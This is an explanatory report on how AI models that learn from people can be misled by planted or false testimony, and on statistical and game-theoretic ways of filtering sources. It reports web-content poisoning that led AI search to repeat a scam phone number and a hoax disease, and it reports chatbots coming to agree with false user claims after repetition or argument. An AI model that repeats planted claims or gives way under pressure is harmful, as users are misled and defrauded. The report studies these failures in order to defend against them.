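# Can an AI that learns from people be deceived, and how can it filter what it is told?

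## Why an AI must learn from people, and how it can be misled

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on language models, which are programs that learn to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. People wrote most of that text, and they also write the web pages these systems look up to answer questions and the messages the systems receive. The systems therefore pick up people's mistakes, and sometimes their lies, along with their knowledge.

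In August 2025 the Washington Post reported that Google had given Alex Rivlin, a real estate developer, a scammer's phone number. Rivlin had searched for the customer service number of the cruise company Royal Caribbean before a trip to Europe, and the fake number appeared in the AI Overview, a machine-written summary that Google shows with its search results. The person who answered knew about shuttle services and fees. Rivlin gave his card details, agreed to pay $768, and later found bogus charges. BABL AI's *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud* says analysts recognised an old trick in which scammers plant fake numbers across websites, which AI systems then repeat. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* adds that the Post's reporter also found the number in ChatGPT, and attached to other cruise lines.

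Nothing suggests that the software had bad aims. It was supposed to find the number a traveller asked for, but it sent him to a thief because it relied on a planted claim. It "believed" the claim in the limited sense that it wrote as if the claim were true.

So people can deceive an AI that learns from them. It is less clear how far a determined liar can mislead it, and how much filtering can help, since any filter will also reject some true statements.

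In this report, *testimony* is what a person says or writes, in court or elsewhere, taken as a reason to believe it. A *source* is anyone or anything a report comes from, such as a person, organisation, website or document. *Deception* is communication meant to cause a false belief, whether through false statements or selected true ones. A *filter* is any rule for deciding which reports to believe, doubt, give less weight or remove. The *provenance* of a claim is the record of where it came from and who passed it on.

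### Why an AI cannot check everything itself

An AI can check some of what people tell it, but Antoni Diller's *Everyday Belief-Acquisition* (2000) gives two reasons why nobody can check everything. Diller is a computer scientist who wanted to build machines that learn by being told things, and he began with how humans do it. First, investigating a single assertion takes time, and people hear and read a great many every day. Second, and more fundamentally, checking one statement means taking many others for granted, most of which have not been checked either. For example, to compare a telephone number with the one on Royal Caribbean's website, a system has to trust that the website really is Royal Caribbean's.

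Cameras and robot arms would not free a machine from relying on what people tell it. Longworth points out in *Trust in the Dark* that even the belief that you are looking at a tree depends on the people who taught you what to call trees. His plainest example is your date of birth, which you know only because others told you. He also wonders how a reader who asks for two independent sources could know that they aren't one source with two pseudonyms. The cruise scam exploits this weakness, since a number that appears on many pages looks well confirmed.

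### Earned trust and default trust

Since at least the eighteenth century, philosophers have argued about when to believe other people, and two positions from that time still frame the debate.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we have reason to believe what people say only because experience has usually found their reports to be true. Trust should therefore be as strong as that record. A hundred cases with a single exception justify a fairly strong expectation, while a hundred cases against fifty leave a doubtful one. Hume also listed grounds for suspicion: witnesses who contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or hesitate or protest too violently. The more unusual the alleged fact, the more it counts against the report. Philosophers now call this family of views reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia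 of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes it as requiring a hearer to have positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Critics reply that hardly anyone has the time or means to collect such reasons, and that a hearer who relies on Bill to vouch for Alice will soon need somebody to vouch for Bill.

In a passage from 1764 in *The Philosophy of Reid*, Thomas Reid described two natural instincts, one to speak the truth and the other to believe what people tell us. Without the second, he argued, no one would accept anything before examining it, and most people could not find reasons to believe "the thousandth part" of what they hear. He also argued that if people learned to trust from experience, trust would be weakest in children and strongest in the old and worldly, when the opposite is plainly true. But he thought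 that reason, as it matures, "learns to suspect testimony in some cases" and to reject it in others. Non-reductionists, who follow Reid today, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason to doubt the report. Critics reply that a reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, yet would still be foolish to take the blogger's word.

Neither view fits a language model well. Hume's test requires the hearer to compare reports with facts, but a model that has learned from text can usually compare them only with other reports. Reid's default depends on the honesty of speakers. He thought that even the greatest liars "speak truth a hundred times" for every lie. That is a poor guide to the web, where a fraudster can publish one lie on a hundred pages, though it may hold for conversation among neighbours.

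The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes hybrid views, and one of them, from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, looks more promising here. In her view, adults need positive reasons to believe a speaker, but young children do not, because they could not have any yet. A model at the start of training is much like the child, because it has no beliefs to test claims against. By the time it answers questions for the public, it has many, so it seems fair to hold it to the adult standard.

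### Diller's rule

Diller's paper is an early attempt to turn these ideas into something a programmer could use. His proposed rule is Reid's principle stated as a command, "Believe what you are told by others". The rule is defeasible, meaning other considerations can override it. Diller's complaint that Reid never says this explicitly is a little unfair, given Reid's remark about learning to suspect testimony. A machine that applied the rule rigidly would adopt socialism from a socialist and liberalism from a liberal, and would soon hold many contradictory beliefs.

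Five kinds of factors override the rule. One is the context. People believe a lecturer sooner than a stranger in a pub who says the same words. Another is the speaker's character, expertise and agenda, which is why customers discount what a salesman claims for his product. Diller adds the manner of delivery, the content and the recipient. The content may be inconsistent, outlandish, or the sort of thing people often lie about. The recipient may already know better, or may have a lot to lose by being wrong. Diller notes that a juror in a murder trial is slower to accept an assertion than the same person would be outside the courtroom.

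All of these must be easy to spot, because the hearer immediately accepts the assertion, rejects it, or flags it for later. In a second stage, the hearer examines a few important beliefs thoroughly. Diller illustrates the difference with James Watson's account of the search for the structure of DNA. Watson had a model in which each base paired with its own kind. When his office-mate Jerry Donohue told him it would not work, Watson took the objection seriously because Donohue knew about hydrogen bonds and had never, in six months, held forth on subjects he knew nothing about. These reasons for trusting Donohue belong to the first stage. They could not go into the scientific paper that followed, which had to argue from evidence.

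Diller also has the hearer remember who said what. If Jones says that beef is safe to eat, the hearer stores the claim and, separately, the fact that Jones made it. This record of where a claim came from is called provenance, and it matters most when trust in the source changes. Someone who discovers a string of errors in a reference work should treat its other entries differently from then on, and may have to revise beliefs taken from it years before. They can do that only if they have a record of which beliefs came from it.

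As a design for a filter, the paper has gaps. It gives no numbers, so a machine could not use it to work out how much an expert's word should outweigh an outlandish claim. Cues such as eye contact have no counterpart in text. A liar can study a list of warning signs as easily as a programmer can, and Diller himself remarks that many charlatans are extremely articulate. In *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* (2014), he concedes that no set of overriding factors could keep out every false belief. Very little has been built, though in 2004 a Birmingham student, Jonathan Lindsay, used defeasible rules to write a belief filter he named "The Electric Monk". *Automating information acquisition* calls the results promising but the project too small to be strong evidence.

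### Mistakes, carelessness, selection and lies

Much false testimony comes from people who mean well. The model that Donohue told Watson would not work rested on mistaken information in respected textbooks, an honest error by writers who fully intended to be right. A careless speaker, by contrast, could have found out the truth but did not bother.

A recent example of carelessness began as a hoax. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania and described it in blogs and preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she left clues that it was fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and she wrote in the methods section that the whole paper was made up and thanked colleagues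 on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements. A peer-reviewed journal article still cited her work and called bixonimania an emerging condition. Whoever wrote that article probably didn't mean to mislead anyone, but they cannot have read what they cited.

Deception includes outright lying, as with the cruise number, and selective truth. A seller who quotes ten glowing reviews and leaves out the ninety bad ones has written nothing false, so a filter that checks statements one at a time will pass all ten. Deceivers also have a reason to adapt to filtering, unlike people who make honest mistakes. A scammer whose trick is blocked can try another, whereas an error in a textbook stays the same when readers grow more careful.

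### Three routes into a language model

Human claims reach a language model through its training text, through documents it retrieves, and through conversation.

A model first learns from people through training, which adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the training text well. In the process, it absorbs much of what the text asserts. Osmanovic Thunström aimed her hoax at this route because she knew that developers draw heavily on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages collected since 2007. Chatbots later suggested bixonimania to users, though only after ruling out more common complaints such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It is less clear whether they had learned it in training, because many chatbots also search the live web. She says the systems picked up her blogs immediately, and training usually takes longer. A claim learned in training is hard to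 trace or remove because the model has no record of which page it came from.

Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to read. It is the most likely route for the cruise number, and probably also for the invented deodorant brand in Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026), which a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend over real products. A claim retrieved this way is still on a web page, so people can take it down. According to TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*, Google removed the fraudulent examples the Post had flagged, while OpenAI said some of the pages were already offline but its systems take time to catch up.

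In conversation, the user supplies the claim directly. Researchers at the University of Arizona tested this by giving seven models 100 false statements, some as simple as a square having five sides, and repeating them up to 50 times in the same chat. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* reports the results. GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of the 100 statements, but after 50 repetitions it agreed with 18. Across all its replies, it affirmed false statements 12.3% of the time, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Argument affected DeepSeek-R1 more than repetition did, raising its rate from 1% to 22.2%, although its sarcasm made some answers hard to classify. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* reports that GPT-3.5 switched back and forth on the same claim in 34 of 100 sequences. All seven models are old by the standards of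 late 2026, so these rates don't show how current models would perform. Deception in conversation also does the most contained damage, which normally ends with the chat unless the system saves what the user told it or a developer later trains on the transcript.

### Two ways for a filter to fail

A filter can accept a false claim (a *false acceptance*) or reject a true one (a *false rejection*). Diller tolerated both kinds of mistake to allow quick decisions, and let his second stage reconsider either kind.

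Hume's essay contains an example of the second. An Indian prince who had never seen water freeze refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says that he "reasoned justly", and perhaps he did, given his evidence, but he was wrong. Suppose the same travellers also tell him about sea monsters, which Hume mentions as another staple of travellers' tales. If the prince rejects every story unlike anything in his own experience, he won't be fooled about the monsters, but he will never learn about ice. If he relaxes that rule enough to believe in ice, he will believe in the monsters too.

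If the prince judges reports only by their strangeness, he can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. To reduce both, he needs a better test. He might check whether a second traveller, who came by a different road and had never met the first, agrees about the frost. Reid counted the impossibility of collusion among the things that can make testimony irresistible, but it is one of the hardest things to establish about a set of web pages.

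### Good aims and false beliefs

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue, but Rivlin's case shows why success at that would not be enough. A system can pursue exactly what its user wants and still harm him if someone else has given it false information. The risk grows as systems move from giving out telephone numbers to making the calls and payments themselves.

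If an AI learns what people value from what they say, false testimony can distort its aims as well as its beliefs about the world. People are excellent witnesses to some of what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is that your friends are probably very reliable about what music they like, and rather less so about politics. Testimony about values becomes less reliable when people have a reason to shade the answer, or when somebody else answers for them. Suppose an AI that plans the day in a care home learns from the staff that the residents like to be in bed by seven. That may be true, but an early bedtime also suits the staff, and Hume would have counted that interest as grounds for suspicion. Royal Caribbean can look up its own telephone number, but nobody keeps an equivalent record of what the residents want, so the AI would have to ask them and then decide how far to believe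 the answers.

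## How much a report should change a belief

Suppose a care worker tells the planning AI that the residents like to be in bed by seven. Before she spoke, the AI put the chance of that at 30%. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives how much her report should change that estimate.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. When a report arrives:

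new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say the care worker would tell the AI this 90% of the time if the residents did like early nights, and 20% of the time if they didn't. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 4.5 gives new odds of about 1.93, which is a probability of about 66%.

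The second percentage matters more than people often expect. If an early bedtime suits the staff so well that she would say the same thing 80% of the time even when it was false, the ratio falls to 1.125, and her report raises the AI's belief only from 30% to about 33%. Her silence can also be evidence. If she would usually have mentioned a liking for early nights and did not, the AI's belief falls from 30% to about 5%, using the earlier figures of 90% and 20%.

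People usually estimate those percentages from earlier reports that seem similar, but several sets of reports may fit that description. The AI could look at everything this woman has told it, at what care staff generally say about residents, or at what people say about arrangements that save them work. Each set gives a different percentage, and Bayes' rule does not determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

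### Questions with several possible answers

Many questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose a question has K options, and an adviser picks the right one with probability r and is otherwise equally likely to pick any of the K − 1 wrong ones. In this simple case, r measures the adviser's *reliability*, meaning how strongly their reports depend on the truth.

Now the adviser names option A. If A is right, the chance of hearing that was r. If some other option is right, the adviser had to make a mistake, with probability 1 − r, and the mistake had to land on A, which happens one time in K − 1. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of r(K − 1)/(1 − r). Taking the natural logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each adviser gets a weight that a program can simply add up:

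weight = ln[r(K − 1)/(1 − r)]

An adviser who performs at chance has r = 1/K, which gives a weight of zero. Below chance the weight is negative, so hearing the adviser name A makes A less likely. If there are four options and the adviser is right 10% of the time, the odds on A fall to a third of what they were. An adviser that bad usually knows the answer and avoids it, since ignorance alone rarely leads to such low accuracy.

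Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, derived the same weight for websites that disagree about facts. With this weight, an adviser who is wrong half the time is useless on a yes-or-no question but quite valuable on a question with ten options, where the likelihood ratio is 9. That holds only if the adviser's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, whereas a liar's false answers all favor the same option. If every error goes to one particular wrong option, the ratio for that option is r/(1 − r), and the adviser who is wrong half the time is useless again.

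### When the source's reliability is unknown

So far we have assumed that the hearer knows how reliable the source is. They don't know this about a stranger's website, so each report from it is evidence about both the claim and the site's reliability.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this, in which a source either always tells the truth or answers at random. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a source is truthful and a 20% chance that it is tossing a coin, and it asserts something that had only a 1% chance of being true. Imagine 10,000 occasions like this:

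- The claim is true on 100 of them. Truthful sources cover 80 of these and assert the claim every time. Random sources cover the other 20 and assert it 10 times.
- The claim is false on the other 9,900. Truthful sources never assert it. Random sources cover 1,980 of these and assert it 990 times.

That makes 1,080 assertions. The claim is true in 90 of them, so its probability has risen from 1% to about 8%. Only 80 come from truthful sources, so trust in the source has dropped from 80% to about 7%.

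This protects well against a source that makes wild claims. Suppose the source's next claim is an ordinary one with a 50% chance of being true. At the original level of trust, its report would have raised that chance to 90%. At the new, lower level, the report raises the chance to only 54%.

But the same rule also leads the hearer to distrust honest people who report surprising news. On 80 of the 90 occasions when the unlikely claim was true, a truthful source was reporting it, and the hearer still judged that source unreliable. That distrust then extends to ordinary claims, so the prince who refused to believe in frost would also have doubted the travellers about the price of wool.

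The 1% may also be wrong. If an early lie has left a hearer 99% sure of something false, the hearer will give the first honest person to contradict it only a 1% chance of being right. The hearer then barely changes the belief and can end up distrusting the people who could correct it.

Agreement from independent sources is one way an unlikely claim can become believable. For example, a second stranger and then a third might make the same claim, each with the same 80% chance of being truthful and no contact with the others.

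| Sources asserting the claim | Chance the claim is true | Chance the first source is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 80% |
| One | 8% | 7% |
| Two | 45% | 40% |
| Three | 88% | 78% |

By the third report the hearer mostly believes the claim, and the first source has nearly regained its reputation.

An unlikely story can end up more credible than a likely one. Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. In a police line-up, for example, two witnesses might each have an even chance of knowing the culprit, and otherwise pick at random. If there are two equally likely suspects and both witnesses name the same man, the chance that he did it is 90%. If there are a hundred equally likely suspects, he is far less likely to be the culprit before the witnesses speak, but the chance is 99% after both name him, because two people guessing at random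 would rarely pick the same man.

### A liar who is consistent

Bovens and Hartmann's model does not account for a source that is wrong on purpose. The philosopher Erik Olsson let reliability range from 0, for a source whose reports are always false, to 1, for one whose reports are always true. The hearer judges how likely each value in that range is and updates those judgments with every report.

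That doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a hearer's average estimate of a source's reliability is two-thirds, the hearer gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and the source makes the claim three times. If the hearer updates after each assertion, belief in the claim rises to 67%, then 80%, then 90%. Trust in the source also rises, to about 75%, because the source keeps agreeing with what the hearer now thinks, even though nobody has checked the claim. Part of the rise in belief is an error, because the hearer uses trust gained from the earlier assertions to give extra weight to the later ones. Weighing all three together from the original starting point gives 80% instead of 90%, but trust in the source still rises.

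Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested Olsson's approach with simulated hearers. Each hearer received ten reports from one source and revised both its belief and its trust in the source along the way. These hearers were about as accurate as simpler ones whose trust stayed fixed at about two-thirds, and neither kind coped with a source whose reports were usually false. A hearer that starts out mildly trusting takes a liar's consistency as a sign of reliability, and it can only detect the mistake by comparing some of the reports with the facts.

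Knowing how many people lie, without knowing which ones, helps less than one might hope. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) simulated communities of 64 agents trying to learn whether a new option was better than an old one. The old option succeeded half the time and the new one 50.1% of the time. Some agents reported their results falsely, and everyone knew what share of reports to expect from honest agents. In some runs the agents trusted all reports anyway, and in others they discounted every report to match that share. Neither approach was both faster and more likely to reach the right answer. Discounting every report weakens the honest ones along with the false ones. Lies also slowed the communities down. When all agents were honest, nine runs in ten had settled by step 657. When only a quarter of agents were reliable and the others reported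 the opposite of what they saw, fewer than one run in four had settled by then.

### Why ten copies count as one

When sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten care workers who had never compared notes, each with a ratio of 4.5, would together multiply the odds by about 3.4 million.

Now suppose nine of them only repeat what the first one said. All ten then make the claim whenever the first one does, whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio for the whole group is still 4.5. The cruise scam exploits the mistake of counting them as ten pieces of evidence. Honest outlets can cause the same mistake by repeating each other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs among the false stories that spread across many sources.

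Most real groups of sources fall between copying and independence. Statisticians summarise this with an effective number of sources, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten sources count as ten when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers, make the same mistakes. It tested ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of instruction each. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 5. Better models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three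 different companies, yet a panel of the three had an error correlation of 0.56 and made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with nine somewhat older models. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, but independent judges with the same individual records should have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

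The effective number measures how much averaging reduces error, not how accurate a majority vote will be, and Hossain and colleagues warn against reading it as if 3.5 judges could replace the ten. Still, both results weaken the case for checking a doubtful claim by asking several chatbots, which may all have drawn on the same page.

### Working out who is reliable from disagreement

A program can estimate which sources are more reliable even when nobody has an answer key. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, the statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records when observers disagreed and nobody knew the true answer. Computer scientists now call the wider family of such methods truth discovery.

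Here is a simplified version. Five travel websites say whether seven museums open on Mondays.

| Website | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| E | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

1. Guess the truths. A majority vote settles the first six museums by four votes to one. Museum 7 comes out as closed, by three votes to two.

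2. Score the sources. A and B match the guesses on six museums out of seven, while C, D and E match on five. To stop any website from getting a perfect score and an infinite weight, add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each. The scores become 7/9 and 6/9.

3. Reweight. With two options, the weight is ln[r/(1 − r)], which gives 1.25 each to A and B and 0.69 each to the others. For museum 7, "yes" now has 2.51 and "no" has 2.08, so the answer flips to open.

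4. Repeat. Measured against the new guesses, A and B match on all seven museums and the others on only four. Their weights move to 2.08 and 0.22. No answer changes this time, so the process stops.

The program has rejected the majority's answer without anyone telling it a correct one. Dawid and Skene's full method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses and gives each source a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can learn that a website is reliable about museums that are open but often wrong about those that are closed.

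The result depends on A and B being independent. If B copied A, the two should count as one website, and the conclusion about museum 7 goes back to closed.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), the best-known survey of the field, shows how easy it is to expect too much of truth discovery. In its example, three sources give birthplaces for six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, yet the method sides with Source 2, which says Hawaii. It is hard to see how it could, because Sources 2 and 3 have the same pattern of agreement. They agree with each other against Source 1 about Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, and all three sources disagree about Gandhi. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 about Washington and with Source 3 about Obama. This pattern gives no reason to trust Source 2 over Source 3. Readers prefer Source 2 because they already know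 where Obama was born.

### How a coordinated majority wins

Dong and colleagues give an example in which scoring by agreement makes matters worse. Five sources list where five database researchers work. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3 and made a few mistakes in copying.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
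| 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

A majority vote gets three of the five answers wrong. Scored against the majority's answers, Sources 3 and 4 get five out of five and Source 5 gets four, while Source 1, which is right about all five, gets only two. Weighting the sources by these scores then gives the copied errors even more influence, and repeating the process will not recover the truth.

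On yes-or-no questions, the reports alone can't show whether most sources are honest or most are liars. If you take any solution, reverse every answer, and change each source's reliability from r to 1 − r, the new solution fits the reports exactly as well. The method picks the solution in which most sources are honest because it starts from a majority vote. Any guarantee against a hostile majority therefore needs outside information, such as a few answers already known to be right.

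It helps to detect the copying, which Dong and colleagues do by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources will seldom make the same mistake, though careful ones will often agree on the truth. Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. In their formula, each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each shared false answer multiplies them by about 40. Each disagreement cuts the odds to a fifth.

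A program needs the true answers to spot copiers, but it has to discount the copiers to find the true answers. Dong and colleagues handle this by estimating both repeatedly. In their example, the program at first puts the probability of copying between Sources 1 and 2 at 87%, because they share three answers. That estimate falls once the program classifies the shared answers as true. By the fourth round it has the correct answers for all five researchers, and by the eleventh it rates Source 1 at 97% accuracy and Source 3 at 40%. Dong and colleagues stress that the program must check for copying from the first round. Otherwise the copied values win the first vote, and the copiers then seem to share only true answers.

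The method can mistake a popular misconception for copying, since independent people may repeat the same outdated fact. It also has trouble with a careful liar whose hundred websites are accurate except for one phone number. When errors are strongly correlated, clever weighting recovers little of the lost accuracy. Kohli measured the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy it would have had with independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

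### Paying for honesty, and the surprisingly popular answer

Economists have designed payments that make honesty worthwhile for people answering questions, even when nobody can check the answers. The best-known approach, *peer prediction*, pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose a new restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. Diners enjoy their meal 80% of the time at a good restaurant and 30% of the time at a bad one. A diner who enjoyed their meal should think there is about a 66% chance that the next diner will enjoy theirs, while a diner who didn't should put the chance at about 41%. The organiser turns each report into the matching forecast, compares it with what another diner reports, and pays 1 minus the square of the error. If the other diner is honest, a diner who enjoyed the meal can expect to earn about 0.78 by saying so and 0.71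 by denying it.

That proviso is a serious weakness. If all the diners agree to say "good" whatever they ate, each earns about 0.89, more than any of them would get by telling the truth. The scheme also works only if the organiser knows the percentages and the payment outweighs whatever a diner might gain by lying, which it won't for a diner who owns a rival restaurant.

The *surprisingly popular* rule, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues developed, is meant for cases where most people honestly believe a wrong answer. It asks people for their own answer and for a guess at how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 65% of a group believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 35% know that Sydney isn't the capital, but they also know the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to make it. On average,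 the group predicts that 83% will say Sydney. Only 65% do, so "not Sydney" is more common than predicted, and the rule picks it.

The rule assumes that people who know the truth also know roughly what everyone else believes, and that everyone answers sincerely. If some people don't, the rule can do worse than a simple vote. Suppose 80% of a group know the right answer and expect only 5% to get it wrong. The other 20% agree in advance to give the same false answer and to predict that nobody else will. The average prediction for the false answer is 4% but its actual share is 20%, so the rule picks it, whereas a majority vote would have rejected it. Neither scheme suits the open web either, where payment doesn't depend on a page's accuracy and pages don't include forecasts of what other pages will say.

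### When a trusted source turns out to have lied

Suppose the AI raised its probability from 30% to 66% because of what the care worker said, and later learns that she made up her answer without asking anyone. If her answer had no connection with the truth, its likelihood ratio was 1, so the AI should divide its odds by 4.5, which returns the probability to 30%.

The AI's estimate shouldn't go below 30%. A liar's claim is evidence against what it asserts only if the liar is more likely to make it when it is false. If she would have claimed that residents like early nights 20% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it wasn't, the AI should drop to about 9%. Most liars aren't that consistent. A fraudster's website may get the cruise company's name, ships and ports right and lie only about the phone number.

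Besides taking back the one claim, the AI has to find any other reports that came from the same person, such as a colleague's note that repeats what she said. It also has to correct its trust in other sources that her lie affected. Sources that agreed with her may have gained trust they did not earn, while honest sources that contradicted her may have lost trust unfairly. For example, the AI's trust in the honest person who contradicted a 99% belief fell from 80% to 7%. If that belief rested entirely on a lie, and the question is 50-50 without it, then the contradiction was not surprising. The AI's trust in that person should return to 80%, and its confidence in their claim should rise to 90%.

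The safe way to make these repairs is to keep the original reports, remove the bad ones, and recalculate everything. They can't be made by adjusting the latest numbers, because the lie has already affected them. Recalculating requires a record of where each report came from, which a language model lacks for its training text.

The AI also has to decide how far to trust the care worker in future. In Bovens and Hartmann's strict model, a truthful source never makes a mistake, so one proven falsehood permanently reduces trust to zero. That is too harsh for honest people, who sometimes get things wrong. Hunter and Tadey's *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* describes a program that adjusts trust one topic at a time. In their example, a listener trusts a radio announcer to know whether it is sunny but doesn't trust him much on humidity. Each false report about sunshine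 takes a point off his score for sunshine, and each correct one adds a point.

Judging a source separately on each topic is sensible for mistakes, since someone can know about sunshine and not humidity. It works less well for lies. If a true report raises a source's score as much as a false one lowers it, a liar can offset each lie with one accurate weather report, or build up a high score before lying. A discovered lie is also evidence of motive, which may affect what the source says on other topics. If the care worker invented the residents' bedtime because it made her shift easier, the AI should also be more careful about what she says on mealtimes and baths, though she may be as reliable as before on which residents like jazz.

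## What a deliberate deceiver can and cannot achieve

The care worker had a fixed chance of saying something false, which the AI only had to estimate. A deliberate deceiver chooses what to say by predicting how the AI will react. If the AI gives extra weight to pages with footnotes, the deceiver adds footnotes, and they stop being good evidence that a page is reliable.

Economists study this as a game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who has to act. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. In an equilibrium, the receiver knows how the sender decides what to say, but not what the sender knows. Similarly, a customer may know how car salesmen talk without knowing whether a particular car is sound.

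Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that in the simplest case, a sender who always wants the same thing and can say anything without penalty cannot persuade a rational receiver. If some message worked, he would send it whatever the facts were, so the receiver would learn nothing from it. The cruise scam still worked because most pages that list a customer service number are honest, and a reader can't easily tell which ones are not.

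A sender can persuade a receiver when something connects the sender's words to the facts. Frechette (2017) distinguishes the three best-known models by whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender has committed in advance to a way of reporting.

### Cheap talk

In cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it. The receiver can still learn from the message if the two sides share some interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when those interests only partly align, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

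Suppose an AI sets budgets for hospital departments. The head of a department knows how much it needs, and any amount from nothing to $100,000 is equally likely. The AI wants to give the department exactly what it needs. The head wants $10,000 more than that, but not much more, because she would have to explain a large surplus.

A head who wants $10,000 more than she needs can't credibly give an exact figure. If the AI believed her, she would add $10,000. If the AI subtracted $10,000 to compensate, she would add $20,000. But the AI can believe a rough statement. Let "low" mean less than $30,000 and "high" mean $30,000 to $100,000, and let the AI respond with the average of each range, $15,000 or $65,000. Exaggerating would now bring her an extra $50,000, which is more than she wants. A head who needs exactly $30,000 wants $40,000, which is $25,000 away from both amounts. Anyone who needs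 less prefers $15,000, and anyone who needs more prefers $65,000, so nobody gains by lying.

If she wanted only $5,000 extra, she could credibly distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about $13,000 and $47,000. If she wanted $25,000 extra or more, the AI would learn nothing from her. The further the two sides' interests diverge, the less the sender can convey. Discarding every biased source would still be a mistake, because the AI can often believe such a source on a coarse question but not on a fine one.

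### When silence is bad news

Sometimes a sender can leave things out but can't lie, perhaps because the law punishes false advertising. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman in this position and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Little gives a simple numerical version, adapted here to hotels. Suppose every hotel has an inspection score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally common, and only those above 50 publish theirs. Guests will assume that a silent hotel has a score of about 25, so a hotel with 40 would benefit from publishing. Once every hotel above 25 has published, guests assume that silent ones average 12.5, and those with 20 start publishing too. This continues until only the very worst hotels have nothing to gain from publishing. Milgrom calls the guests' attitude "extreme skepticism", and it leads almost every hotel to publish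 its score without being asked.

The argument fails if guests can't tell whether a hotel is hiding anything. Suppose inspectors have visited only half the hotels, and the rest have no score to publish. A silent hotel might then be one they haven't reached. By the same reasoning as before, hotels with scores below about 41 can stay silent, because guests can't tell them apart from the uninspected ones, and the silent group averages about 41. Readers of most web pages are in the same position as these guests. They rarely know what evidence the writer had, so an omission reveals much less than it would in Milgrom's model.

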